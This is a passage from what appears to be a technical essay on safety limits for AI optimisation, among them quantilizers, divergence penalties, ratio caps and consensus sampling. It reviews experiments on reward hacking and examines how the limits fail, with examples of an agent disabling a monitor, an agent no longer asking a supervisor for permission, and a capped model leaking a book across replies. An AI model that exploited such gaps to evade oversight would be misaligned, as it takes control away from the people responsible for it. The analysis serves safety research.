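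Lowering f does not always worsen true performance. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on the average true value of options whose proxy score is in the top fraction f. If the true value has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, lowering f keeps helping. As the error's tail becomes heavier, lowering f stops helping and eventually does harm. The best f therefore depends on the extreme tail of the error, where designers have the least data.

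### Ordinary actions with large hidden effects

Carey's analysis also covers hidden benefits up to some limit c. The guarantee then falls by a further (1/f − 1) × c, because benefits of that size could offset equally large harms in the reference policy's average. With f = 1%, each unit added to c lowers the guarantee by 99 units.

This matters if ordinary actions have large and unpredictable consequences. A routine email might, through a long chain of events, help cause or prevent a disaster. People who send them can't tell which, so the good and bad effects roughly cancel and the average looks harmless. But a quantilizer might keep the harmful emails and drop the beneficial ones. Counting the harms separately doesn't solve the problem, because their average is then already large before it is multiplied by 1/f. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions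 tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and also in repeated games, where the caps of successive choices multiply.

The assumption is probably close enough for a narrow task with short-lived effects, such as answering complaints. It is much less plausible for an agent that runs a company or does research for years, where people would most want a safeguard against unforeseen harm.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximiser with fewer bits?

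One objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximiser limited to log₂(1/f) bits of choice, or 6.6 bits when f = 1%. Suppose a maximiser must specify its strategy in n bits. Given a fixed list of about 2ⁿ random strategies, it can use its n bits to name the best one, which is probably in the top 2⁻ⁿ. It therefore does about as well as a quantilizer with f = 2⁻ⁿ. Conversely, if the reference policy picks strategies by running random programs, any particular n-bit strategy has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller f then does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. On this view, limiting a powerful maximiser to short outputs doesn't make it safe, so quantilizing doesn't either.

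The equivalence holds for the reward the two agents earn, but not for the harm they do. A maximiser that chooses from 128 strategies sampled from the reference policy is best-of-128, so it obeys a cap of 128. The danger comes from a maximiser that can use its few bits to select an action the reference policy almost never takes. If "disable the monitor" is one of 128 available commands, seven bits are enough to choose it every time. If the reference policy gives that command a one-in-a-billion probability, a quantilizer would need f to be about one in a billion, or 30 bits, to choose it every time.

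The objection therefore holds if the reference policy samples random programs, but not if it reliably reflects what careful people do. Real imitators may fall somewhere between, because they may share the bias of Cohen and colleagues' idealised imitator towards simple reward-maximising behaviour.

An agent told only to do well enough might also build a maximiser to do the work. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under its reference distribution. If the reference policy builds a maximiser once in a million tasks, a quantilizer with f = 1% does so at most once in ten thousand. But if the agent's ordinary work includes writing and running optimisation software, the reference probability may be several per cent, and the cap gives almost no protection. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers,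 or to remain one when it improves itself.

### A grid with one false reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tested quantilization in a small grid world. One, two or four goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9. Another tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The quantilizing agent was meant to visit every tile, choose one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stay there. Taylor's definition fixes a fraction of a reference distribution instead of a reward threshold.

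The researchers ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The last row of the table gives the result expected from an exactly even choice among the goal tiles and the false one.

| Average true reward | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard maximiser | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning, which adds randomness | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
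| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the false tile. The quantilizers did far better with two or four goal tiles, although individual runs varied widely because an agent that settled on the false tile earned almost nothing. With a single goal tile, all three thresholds pick out the same two tiles and should give the same average true reward, yet it fell from 0.378 to 0.049 as the threshold rose. Chance can't explain such a gap over 100 runs, so the agent in the program probably didn't choose evenly between the two tiles, even though the definition requires it to.

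The researchers also prove that if 0.1% of states have false rewards and high true rewards are common elsewhere, a quantilizer loses at most about 6% of the best possible reward. The grid doesn't meet the second condition, because most of its tiles are nearly worthless.

Their example shows why it matters whether an agent samples states or actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state and a hundred others all lead to a single state with a false reward. An agent that chooses a state at random ends up in the good one half the time, but an agent that chooses an action at random gets there only about 1% of the time. A quantilizer whose reference policy picked actions uniformly would have the same problem. Its reference policy would already be harmful, so limiting the increase in harm would achieve little.

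### Learning from the best demonstrations

Carey's experiments are closer to Taylor's proposal because their reference policy comes from human play. In each of three simulated tasks, people recorded demonstrations, and a program ranked them by a flawed proxy reward. A neural network then learned to imitate only the top fraction. Carey tested fractions from 50% down to 1% and compared these quantilizers with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

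| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Being far to the right | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score without trapping the ball |

The maximisers exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers had higher true performance than the maximisers in every task.

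Quantilizers compared less favourably with imitation. The quantilizer with f = 1% clearly beat the imitator in Hopper, but larger fractions made little difference there. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. According to Carey's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the maximisers but only partly true of the imitators.

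The results also did not follow the theory. Quantilization helped most in Hopper, but the guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, the only task in which the hidden part could contain harms but no benefits. Carey notes that the quantilizers had access only to samples from the reference policy and that the networks only approximated the intended distribution. Small samples may have hurt the results, since 1% of the pinball demonstrations is about four games. The networks also had no strict ratio cap, for the same reason that a model trained to imitate best-of-n has none.

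### Tests on larger models

No published experiment appears to have run Taylor's quantilizer on a language model. The closest tests use other ways of selecting less aggressively among sampled outputs.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how true reward changes as selection by a proxy gets stronger. True reward may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper proposes methods for finding the peak when true reward rises and then falls, so that selection can stop there. It also introduces best-of-Poisson sampling, which draws a random number of outputs and keeps the best. Like quantilization, this method has a ratio cap, because an event's new probability is at most its reference probability times the average number of draws. But finding the peak requires some measure of true reward, whereas a quantilizer's harm bound holds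 even for harms that nobody has measured.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests softer selection on models that control robots from images and instructions. The software sampled 75 actions and picked one at random, with higher predicted scores making an action more likely to be picked, instead of always taking the top one. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some softer settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

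A quantilizer would have been easy to include in that experiment. Choosing evenly among the ten best of the 75 candidates gives f = 13% and a ratio cap of 7.5, compared with 75 for always taking the best. The experiment could have measured how much the tighter cap raises or lowers safe completion. It would still have shown little about protection against one-in-a-billion events, which are too rare to appear in a test of that size. The case for using quantilizers against such events therefore depends on the proof and on how safe the reference policy is.

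## Do other divergences protect against rare events?

Rényi divergences of order above 1 protect against rare events better than KL does, but less well than a ratio cap. Total variation and reversed KL protect less well than KL. We can compare them by the highest probability each allows a one-in-a-billion event to reach. The published experiments measure average reward, so they don't provide this comparison.

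### Rényi divergences

For any order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

D = ln( Σ new(y) × [new(y)/reference(y)]^(α−1) ) / (α − 1), summed over all outputs y.

KL averages the logarithms of the probability ratios. This formula, one of several equivalent forms in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), averages a power of the ratios and then takes the logarithm, so a few enormous ratios can dominate the result. At order 2 it averages the ratios themselves, and Zhang and colleagues note that D then equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence.

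In the password example, the wordier policy's KL divergence from the reference is about fifteen times the leakier policy's. But the chi-squared divergence is higher for the leakier policy, at 1.00 compared with 0.19 for the wordier one. The leak contributes almost all of that 1.00.

To find how likely an event can become, we again merge all outputs into two outcomes, the event and its absence. Merging can't increase a Rényi divergence, so

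e^((α−1)D) ≥ s^α / p^(α−1) + (1 − s)^α / (1 − p)^(α−1).

The second term is never negative. Dropping it and rearranging gives

s ≤ (p × e^D)^((α−1)/α).

*Differential privacy from axioms* (2025) lists this bound among the known properties of Rényi divergence. At order 2, the bound is the square root of p × e^D. For a one-in-a-billion event, that is 0.005% at 1 nat and 0.47% at 10 nats. The table gives exact maximums, found by solving the full inequality.

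| Order | 1 nat | 10 nats | 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 5.9% | 52% | 97% |
| 1.1 | 2.4% | 29% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 0.075% | 2.8% | 79% |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 0.0041% | 0.47% | 70% |
| 4 | 0.000037% | 0.032% | 58% |
| Infinite (ratio cap) | 0.00000027% | 0.0022% | 49% |

Even an order slightly above 1 helps, but the simple bound doesn't show this. At order 1.1 and 1 nat, it gives 17%, which is higher than the true maximum under KL. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) explains that as the order approaches 1, the divergence shrinks, which lowers the bound, but the exponent also shrinks, which raises it again.

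Rarity also gives more protection under these divergences than under KL. Making an event a thousand times rarer divides its maximum probability by about 32 at order 2, and by a thousand under a ratio cap. At every order, 20.7 nats is enough for the policy to make the event certain.

Chi-squared still requires a small budget if the target is strict. Keeping a one-in-a-billion event below one in a million requires a limit of 0.001 nats at order 2, compared with 6.9 nats for a ratio cap. Keeping it below one in ten thousand allows an order-2 limit of about 2.4 nats, which leaves much more room for useful training.

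Zhang and colleagues also derive the policy that earns the most reward under a limit on Rényi divergence of order α. It gives zero probability to outputs below some reward threshold t and multiplies the probability of the others by a factor proportional to (reward − t)^(1/(α−1)). At α = 2 the factor grows linearly with reward, whereas under KL it grows exponentially. As α rises towards infinity, the exponent falls to zero and every output above the threshold gets the same factor, which makes the policy a quantilizer.

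### Average harm under chi-squared

A similar argument limits average harm. At order 2, the new policy's average harm is at most the square root of the product of e^D and the reference policy's average squared harm. This bound is useful only if that average squared harm is finite.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1, unlike a KL limit, keeps the average reward finite when rewards have Weibull-type tails, including many heavy ones. Their theorem doesn't cover the still heavier tails of Pareto distributions, for which a chi-squared limit, like a KL limit, can fail to keep the average finite.

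Suppose harm is never below 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t^1.5. Its average is 3, but the average of its square is infinite. If a policy raises the chance of harm above a million from one in a billion to one in 100,000, average harm rises to about 33, with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1. If the policy instead raises the chance of harm above ten billion to one in a billion, average harm is again about 33 and the divergence falls to 0.001. Limits on higher-order divergences can bound average harm for heavier-tailed distributions than a chi-squared limit can.

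### Total variation

The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A limit of δ therefore means s ≤ p + δ. If δ is 1%, an event's probability can rise to 1% whether it was originally one in a billion, one in a trillion or zero.

Under a total variation limit, moving a percentage point of probability uses the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it. A policy trained for reward should therefore move as much probability as the limit allows to the highest-scoring action. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for agents under this limit, an action can become more likely only if it is optimal for the reward, even when the reference policy imitates trusted people perfectly.

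In the complaints example, the chance of a $1,000 overpayment would rise from 0.1% to 20.1% under a total variation limit of 20%. The extra probability would come from the lowest-rated actions, such as closing the complaint. The expected loss per complaint would rise from $1 to $201, compared with $5 for the quantilizer with f = 20%.

### Reversed KL

Reversed KL runs from the reference policy to the new one, so it weights each log ratio by the reference probability. For an event that starts out very rare, the two-outcome formula reduces to almost exactly

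ln(1/(1 − s)).

The reference probability p has dropped out, so raising the event to 50% takes 0.69 nats and raising it to 99% takes 4.6, whether it began at one in a billion or one in a trillion. A budget of 1 nat allows 63%, and 10 nats allow 99.995%. Reversed KL increases as ordinary outputs become rarer, and it becomes infinite only if the event is completely certain, since that would remove those outputs altogether.

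This direction matters because imitation learning uses it. A model trained to predict what people do minimises the divergence from the people to the model. If that divergence falls to 0.01 nats, the model could still, about 1% of the time, do something that no one in the data would ever do. Cohen and colleagues show that the divergences from the trained policy to the reference policy and from the trusted people to the reference policy can both be tiny while the divergence from the trained policy to the people is infinite.

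### A cap with exceptions

Differential privacy has a rule that is less strict than a ratio cap:

s ≤ Cp + δ, for every event.

With δ = 0 this is the ordinary cap, and with C = 1 it is a total variation limit.

One way to satisfy the rule is to let a small set of outputs exceed the cap, provided the new policy produces them with a total probability of at most δ. The bound then follows as it did in Vyas and colleagues' lemma. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) defines probabilistic differential privacy with this kind of exception.

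The exceptional outputs may be exactly the harmful ones. With C = 10 and δ at one in a million, the probability of a one-in-a-billion event can rise to 1.01 in a million, nearly all of it from δ. Lowering C or starting from a safer reference policy would barely change that figure.

So δ has to be smaller than the risk the developer can accept. For the service that sends a million replies a day, a δ of one in a million allows an extra password leak every day. Limiting the extra leaks to one a year requires a δ of about 2.7 in a billion. Even then, the rule doesn't limit average harm, because a single exceptional output could do any amount of damage.

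A Rényi limit guarantees a rule of this kind. At order 10, a limit of 1 nat means that at most about 8 replies in a million can have a probability ratio above 10. At order 2, the same limit guarantees only that no more than 27% of replies exceed that ratio.

### Chi-squared as a penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalising chi-squared as well as KL when training on human preferences. They define chi-squared with an extra factor of one half and subtract β times the sum of the two divergences from the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy makes no output more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as before. With KL alone, the limit is exp(R/β).

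At the same β, the combined penalty limits rare behaviours far more than a KL penalty does. Suppose a one-in-a-billion behaviour earns one point more than everything else. At β = 0.04, the best policy under a KL penalty shows it 98.6% of the time, while the best policy under the combined penalty shows it 23 times in a billion. For the behaviour to reach 50% under the combined penalty, β would have to fall to about two billionths.

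The protection is also less fragile when training stops short of the optimum. At β = 0.1, a policy that scores 0.01 below the optimum can show the behaviour in about 0.0014% of replies, compared with 1.8% under KL alone. The 0.0014% rate is still more than a thousand times the rate at the optimum.

Huang and colleagues mainly address errors in the learned reward. In their example, a common action is moderately good, one rare action is excellent, and another rare action is bad. The training data may contain neither rare action, so the reward model can confuse them. If we set the bad action's reference probability to one in a billion and β to 0.025, the best policy under a KL penalty takes the bad action 49% of the time. Under the combined penalty, the best policy takes it about 20 times in a billion.

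Their experiment is less direct. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using either their method or direct preference optimization (DPO), which corresponds to a KL penalty. They then used GPT-4o to measure how often each model's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate with chi-squared | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
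| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference is within the noise. Chi-squared helped when training ran longer or the penalty was weak. This is partly because it is a stronger penalty at the same β, and the models trained with it stayed closer to the reference in KL. The win rates measure average quality, and the experiment did not test any rare behaviour.

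### Chi-squared on the states a policy reaches

Small changes in an agent's actions can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of an insulin-dosing policy. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the distribution of actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

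They prove that this can prevent reward hacking on average. Suppose the proxy correlates with the true reward at r under the reference policy. If the proxy rises by at least √((1 − r²)χ²) standard deviations, the true reward can't fall below the reference policy's. With r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, this guarantee requires the proxy to rise by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs at each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

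| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
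| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

For insulin dosing, switching from actions to occupancy mattered far more than switching from KL to chi-squared. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato task, a small grid world where a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The chatbot's gain of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, which was 0.27. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the action and occupancy penalties are equivalent. These results are again averages, so they can't show whether chi-squared restrained a one-in-a-billion event.

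In a follow-up paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) report that policies trained with the occupancy penalty still visited states and actions that the reference policy rarely or never reached. In theory, the penalty for such visits should be huge. But a second neural network has to estimate the probability ratios, and the original method gave that network too few updates. Training it for longer considerably reduced these visits.

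Liu and colleagues prove that the estimated ratios become accurate with enough data, but the error they bound is an average under the reference policy. Misjudging the ratio by a million for a one-in-a-billion action adds only 0.001 to that average. They also excluded episodes with uncovered states and actions when computing worst-case reward, and reported the frequency of those episodes separately. They found no such episodes in two tasks, but say the network may have missed rare events, and leave better handling of these cases to future work.

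Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 on a language model with their artificially heavy-tailed rewards. Under KL, the score from the stronger reward model had risen and then collapsed, but with the higher orders it usually rose and levelled off. Orders 2 and 4 also reduced the extreme scores in their gibberish attack. They kept β at 1 throughout, and a higher order gives a larger divergence for the same policy, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty. They measured rewards and their tails, but not how often any particular rare behaviour occurred.

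The ratios are easier to obtain for language models, because software can calculate the exact probability of any sampled reply under both models, but it still has to estimate the average ratio from samples. For example, a policy can use 1 nat at order 2 to raise a one-in-a-billion event to 0.0041%. There is about a two-thirds chance that the event never appears in 10,000 sampled replies. The estimated chi-squared divergence would then be almost zero, when the true value is 1.7.

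## What do ratio caps cost over long outputs and in usefulness?

Ratio caps on successive tokens or actions multiply, so a cap that looks strict for one token can allow almost anything over a long reply. A cap on the whole reply avoids this, but it can forbid harmless changes of style. It also limits rare good solutions as much as rare harmful ones.

### Caps multiply

If a cap lets each token become at most e^0.05 (about 1.05) times as likely, given the text before it, these ratios multiply, and a 400-token reply can become up to e^20 (about 485 million) times as likely. A one-in-a-billion behaviour could then reach 49%.

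| Reply length (tokens) | Largest ratio for the reply at 0.05 nats per token | Increase allowed per token if the whole reply has a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 26% |
| 100 | 148 | 4.7% |
| 400 | 485 million | 1.2% |
| 2,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 0.23% |

A policy can reach these limits. Suppose an agent takes 400 steps, and at each step the reference policy has a 4.9% chance of asking a supervisor for permission. Under the reference policy, about one run in 485 million finishes without a request. If training removes the requests and scales up the probabilities of the other actions in proportion, the agent never asks, even though each of those actions becomes only 1.05 times as likely.

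Per-token caps work much better against behaviours that a few tokens decide. If a reply reveals a password in its first eight tokens, that opening can become at most 1.5 times as likely under a cap of 0.05 nats per token, however long the reply is. A KL budget of 20 nats for the whole reply does not provide this limit.

### Harm in the pattern of choices

Caps on separate decisions multiply in the same way. Suppose an agent plays two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and earning that amount, and the reference policy picks numbers uniformly. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with f = 12.5% always picks two numbers above 0.875. Such pairs make up 1/64 of all pairs, so each becomes 64 times as likely. An agent that quantilizes both games together with the same f picks from the best eighth of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5, so each becomes eight times as likely.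 If all the harm comes from pairs with both numbers above 0.875, separate quantilization multiplies it by 64 and joint quantilization by 8.

| Policy | Cap on pairs | Average total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1.00 |
| Joint, f = 12.5% | 8 | 1.67 |
| Separate, f = 35.4% in each game | 8 | 1.65 |
| Separate, f = 12.5% in each game | 64 | 1.88 |

Joint quantilization earns slightly more at the same cap, but the agent has to rank whole sequences of decisions, which is hard when it must react to events as they happen.

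Separate quantilization is acceptable if each game causes its own harm and the total is the sum of those harms. Each game's harm then rises at most eightfold, and so does the total. But harm can depend on the combination of choices. For example, a trading agent might buy or sell one share every minute, with a reference policy that decides by a fair coin flip. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. An agent that trades according to the code of a malicious program makes each choice only twice as likely as it is under the reference policy, but it makes the whole sequence 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

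The example is contrived, but an agent that writes software line by line can also do harm by combining lines that are each harmless.

When harms add up, quantilization extends to repeated decisions. Suppose an agent moves between finitely many states, and each visit to a state does an unknown amount of harm. The policy with the best guarantee limits how much more often the agent visits any state than the reference policy would, but doesn't separately limit sequences of visits. If each step counts for less than the one before by a constant factor, this policy can choose its actions from the current state alone, and a computer can find it in polynomial time. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may need to randomize its choices.

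The trading example breaks the assumption that harms add up, unless each state includes the full record of past trades. That would require at least 2^1,000,000 states, far too many for any computer to handle.

### Rejecting outputs that break the cap

Vyas and colleagues enforce a cap on whole outputs with rejection sampling. They draw an output from the trained model and compute the ratio of its probability under that model to its probability under the reference. If the ratio is above a threshold, they discard the output and draw again until one passes.

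Discarding some outputs makes the others more likely, so the true cap is the threshold divided by the share of outputs that pass. If the threshold is 10 and half of all outputs pass, the true cap is 20. If only one output in a million passes, it is 10 million, and each reply takes a million draws on average.

Vyas and colleagues also describe a smoother version, which sometimes accepts an output above the threshold. With a threshold of 10, an output with a ratio of 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing. But if training has made a one-in-a-billion behaviour certain, so that every output has a ratio of a billion, each draw has a one-in-100-million chance of passing. Whichever output finally passes still shows the behaviour, so redrawing until one passes completely undoes the cap.

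Two simple methods prevent this. If the software gives no reply after a rejection, the cap stays at 10. If it replaces the rejected output with a single draw from the reference policy, the cap is at most 11, because the replacement adds at most the output's probability under that policy.

In an experiment with an image generator, Vyas and colleagues set the threshold at 2^500, and 96.5% of images passed. None of the 2,000 images they then generated copied either of the two protected pictures. The guaranteed cap was just under 2^501, or 347 nats, which would be useless against a one-in-a-billion event. They argue that it may still meaningfully limit exact copies, because a model that had never seen a picture might reproduce it with a probability of only about 2^−7680.

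They also trained pairs of language models on separate halves of a dataset and combined each pair. One method gave each possible next token the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescaled these to add up to one. Quality did not suffer, and the larger pair's prediction loss fell slightly, from 3.20 to 3.16. The log of the cap averaged 0.228 per token, about 7% of a token's entropy. Over 400 tokens this adds up to 91 nats, or 63 nats if the 0.228 is in bits, the paper's usual unit.

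A cap that grows with length is less of a problem for copyright than for most dangerous behaviours, because the probability of an exact copy under the reference falls with each token much faster than the cap grows. But the chance that an agent deletes a database does not shrink as its output gets longer. At 0.228 nats per token, the cap on the probability ratio for the whole output passes a billion after roughly a hundred tokens.

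### Anchoring a strong model to a safe one

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) enforces a limit one token at a time. It pairs a safe model, trained only on openly licensed text, with a stronger model that may have memorised copyrighted books. For each token, the method finds the distribution closest to the stronger model's while staying within a set divergence of the safe model's.

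Their main version limits KL divergence, and the solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. Another version limits max-divergence by cutting any probability that exceeds the cap and scaling up the others until the total is one.

In both versions, unused nats carry over to later tokens. Suppose the limit is 0.1 nats per token and the models agree exactly on the first 99 tokens. The software can then use 10 nats on the hundredth. A token with a one-in-a-billion probability could rise to 52% under the KL version, but only to 0.0022% under the max-divergence version.

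The researchers tested how much each method copied from 16 novels. They measured factuality as the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, and had another language model score fluency from 1 to 5. The table gives the best results with Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model, among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the strong and safe models.

| | Factuality | Fluency |
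|---|---|---|
| Safe model with 1.8 billion parameters, alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| The same model anchoring Llama | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| Safe model with 7 billion parameters, alone | 0.16 | 4.1 |
| The same model anchoring Llama | 0.52 | 4.23 |

The combined models were much more accurate than the safe models alone. With the smaller safe model, generation was only about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone.

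But the formal guarantee was weak. Replies could be up to 200 tokens long and the limits ranged from 0.1 to 20 nats per token, so even the strictest setting allowed 20 nats over a 200-token reply, and the loosest allowed 4,000. The evidence that the method reduces copying therefore comes mainly from the measurements.

At a given level of copying, the max-divergence version produced more fluent text than the KL version but made more factual errors. He et al. prefer KL because courts judge whether two works are substantially similar overall, so a single unusually likely token matters little. That argument is reasonable for copyright, but it doesn't apply to a leaked password or a deleted database, where a single event does the harm.

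### Abstaining when models disagree

So far, the developer has had to know which model is safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes only that some number of models in a group are safe, and the developer doesn't need to know which ones.

Suppose a developer has three models and believes that at least two are safe. The software picks a model at random, draws an output from it and computes the output's probability under all three. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. If one model gives a harmful output a probability of 30% and the other two each give it one in a billion, the chance of acceptance is one in 100 million. After a rejection the software tries again, and after R failed attempts it abstains, giving no answer.

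In each round, the chance of returning a particular output is the average of its two lowest probabilities. This can't exceed the output's average probability under the two safe models. Over R rounds, any harmful event is therefore at most R times as likely as it is on average under the two safe models. More generally, if the developer assumes that s models are safe, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

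The drawback of a ratio cap is that the software sometimes abstains. If a single round returns an answer with probability Z, the chance that all R rounds fail and the software abstains is (1 − Z)^R. Z is small when the probabilities of most outputs differ greatly between the safe models.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with an image generator on 30 prompts. Two of their three sources produced ordinary images, and the third produced images that each contained a hidden, fictitious credit card number. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4.

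This was an easy test because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. The third source gave almost every ordinary image a probability of zero, so Z was about one half. The formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, and the observed rates are consistent with these, allowing for the small sample of 30 prompts.

Models trained separately may overlap very little on long outputs. Suppose two safe models each make 400 choices between two tokens. One gives both tokens an equal chance every time, and the other always gives the first a 66% chance. The models differ by about 0.05 nats per token, but their distributions over whole replies overlap by only about 0.1%. With a third, hostile model in the group, Z could be as low as 0.05%. The software would then need an R of about 1,400 to answer half the time, and the risk could be 1,400 times that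 of the safe models.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that overlap may shrink exponentially as outputs get longer. They expect more overlap when the possible answers are tightly constrained, as in a yes-or-no decision. An agent might therefore use consensus sampling to approve or reject an action, even if it can't use the method to write a long plan.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports much more abstention in its simulations, where consensus sampling abstained 72% to 83% of the time on average, depending on how many models were unsafe and whether they colluded. The paper proposes a variant that never abstains. After R failures, this variant returns one of the rejected outputs, chosen using the models' probabilities.

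The variant's risk bound has an extra term, the chance that every round fails multiplied by the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. The paper's proof treats this term as negligible, but the fallback supplies most of the answers if the chance that every round fails is above 70%. In the simulations, between 17% and 32% of the variant's answers came from unsafe models.

### How a capped model can still copy a book

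Information can also leak across many replies, even when each reply is capped. Kalai and colleagues show that one reply from consensus sampling can reveal at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret held by an unsafe model, or about 2.32 bits when R = 4. Each hidden card number had 67 bits, so leaking one would take at least 29 replies.

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2026) proves that such leaks can entirely defeat copyright protection in models that meet Vyas and colleagues' standard. That standard caps how much more likely a reply may be than under a model trained without the copyrighted work. (Aloni Cohen is not the Cohen whose teacher policy learned to stay silent.)

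A capped model can still leak a book over many answers. Suppose the reference model answers every question with a fair coin flip. A cap of 2 lets the trained model raise the probability of either answer from 50% to 100%, so it can answer question 1 with the first bit of the book, question 2 with the second bit, and so on. With a cap of 1.1, the model can give the right bit 55% of the time, and the user can repeat each question until the majority is clear. Aloni Cohen proves that, however tight the cap, some model satisfies it on every prompt and still lets a user recover the entire training dataset with probability above 99%. The number of questions needed grows only polynomially as the dataset gets longer or the cap gets tighter.

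The cap's guarantee still holds for each reply, but the copyright argument fails because it assumes the user takes the work from a single reply. It also assumes the user chooses the prompt independently of the training data, and another of Aloni Cohen's counterexamples violates this assumption with one prompt.

In that example, the training program stores each work under a short description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Vyas and colleagues' method trains two models on separate halves of the data, so only one model has stored the work. When a user enters the description, that model always returns the work, while the other usually gives an ordinary reply. The method takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output, then rescales the results to sum to one. Only the work has a nonzero probability under both models, so it becomes certain, even if its probability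 under the second model is minuscule. Redrawing until an output passes fails in the same way. Vyas and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out because the cap it guarantees depends on how much the two models overlap on each prompt, and here they barely overlap.

Aloni Cohen adds that the standard may still give useful protection in many natural settings. A cap on each reply also still helps against harm that a single reply can do. If every reply is at most ten times as likely to leak a password, the expected number of leaks rises at most tenfold, however many questions users ask.

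Developers can protect against harm spread over many replies by limiting how much any one work influences the trained model itself, as differential privacy does. This protection holds however many questions a user asks. Aloni Cohen proves that the chance of copying is at most about e^ε × β × N, provided that no work's protected content appears in more than one training item. Here ε is the privacy limit, β is the chance that the user would copy a work by accident using a model that never saw it, and N is the number of copyrighted works. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the bound is about 30 million times β, and Cohen considers the result mostly of theoretical interest.

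### Clipping is not a cap against the reference

Many training programs already limit probability ratios, but they do so to keep training stable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, compares each token's probability with its probability under the recent policy that generated the training data. In a common setting, once a rewarded token has become 1.2 times as likely, PPO gives no further credit for raising its probability. GRPO also uses this method, called clipping.

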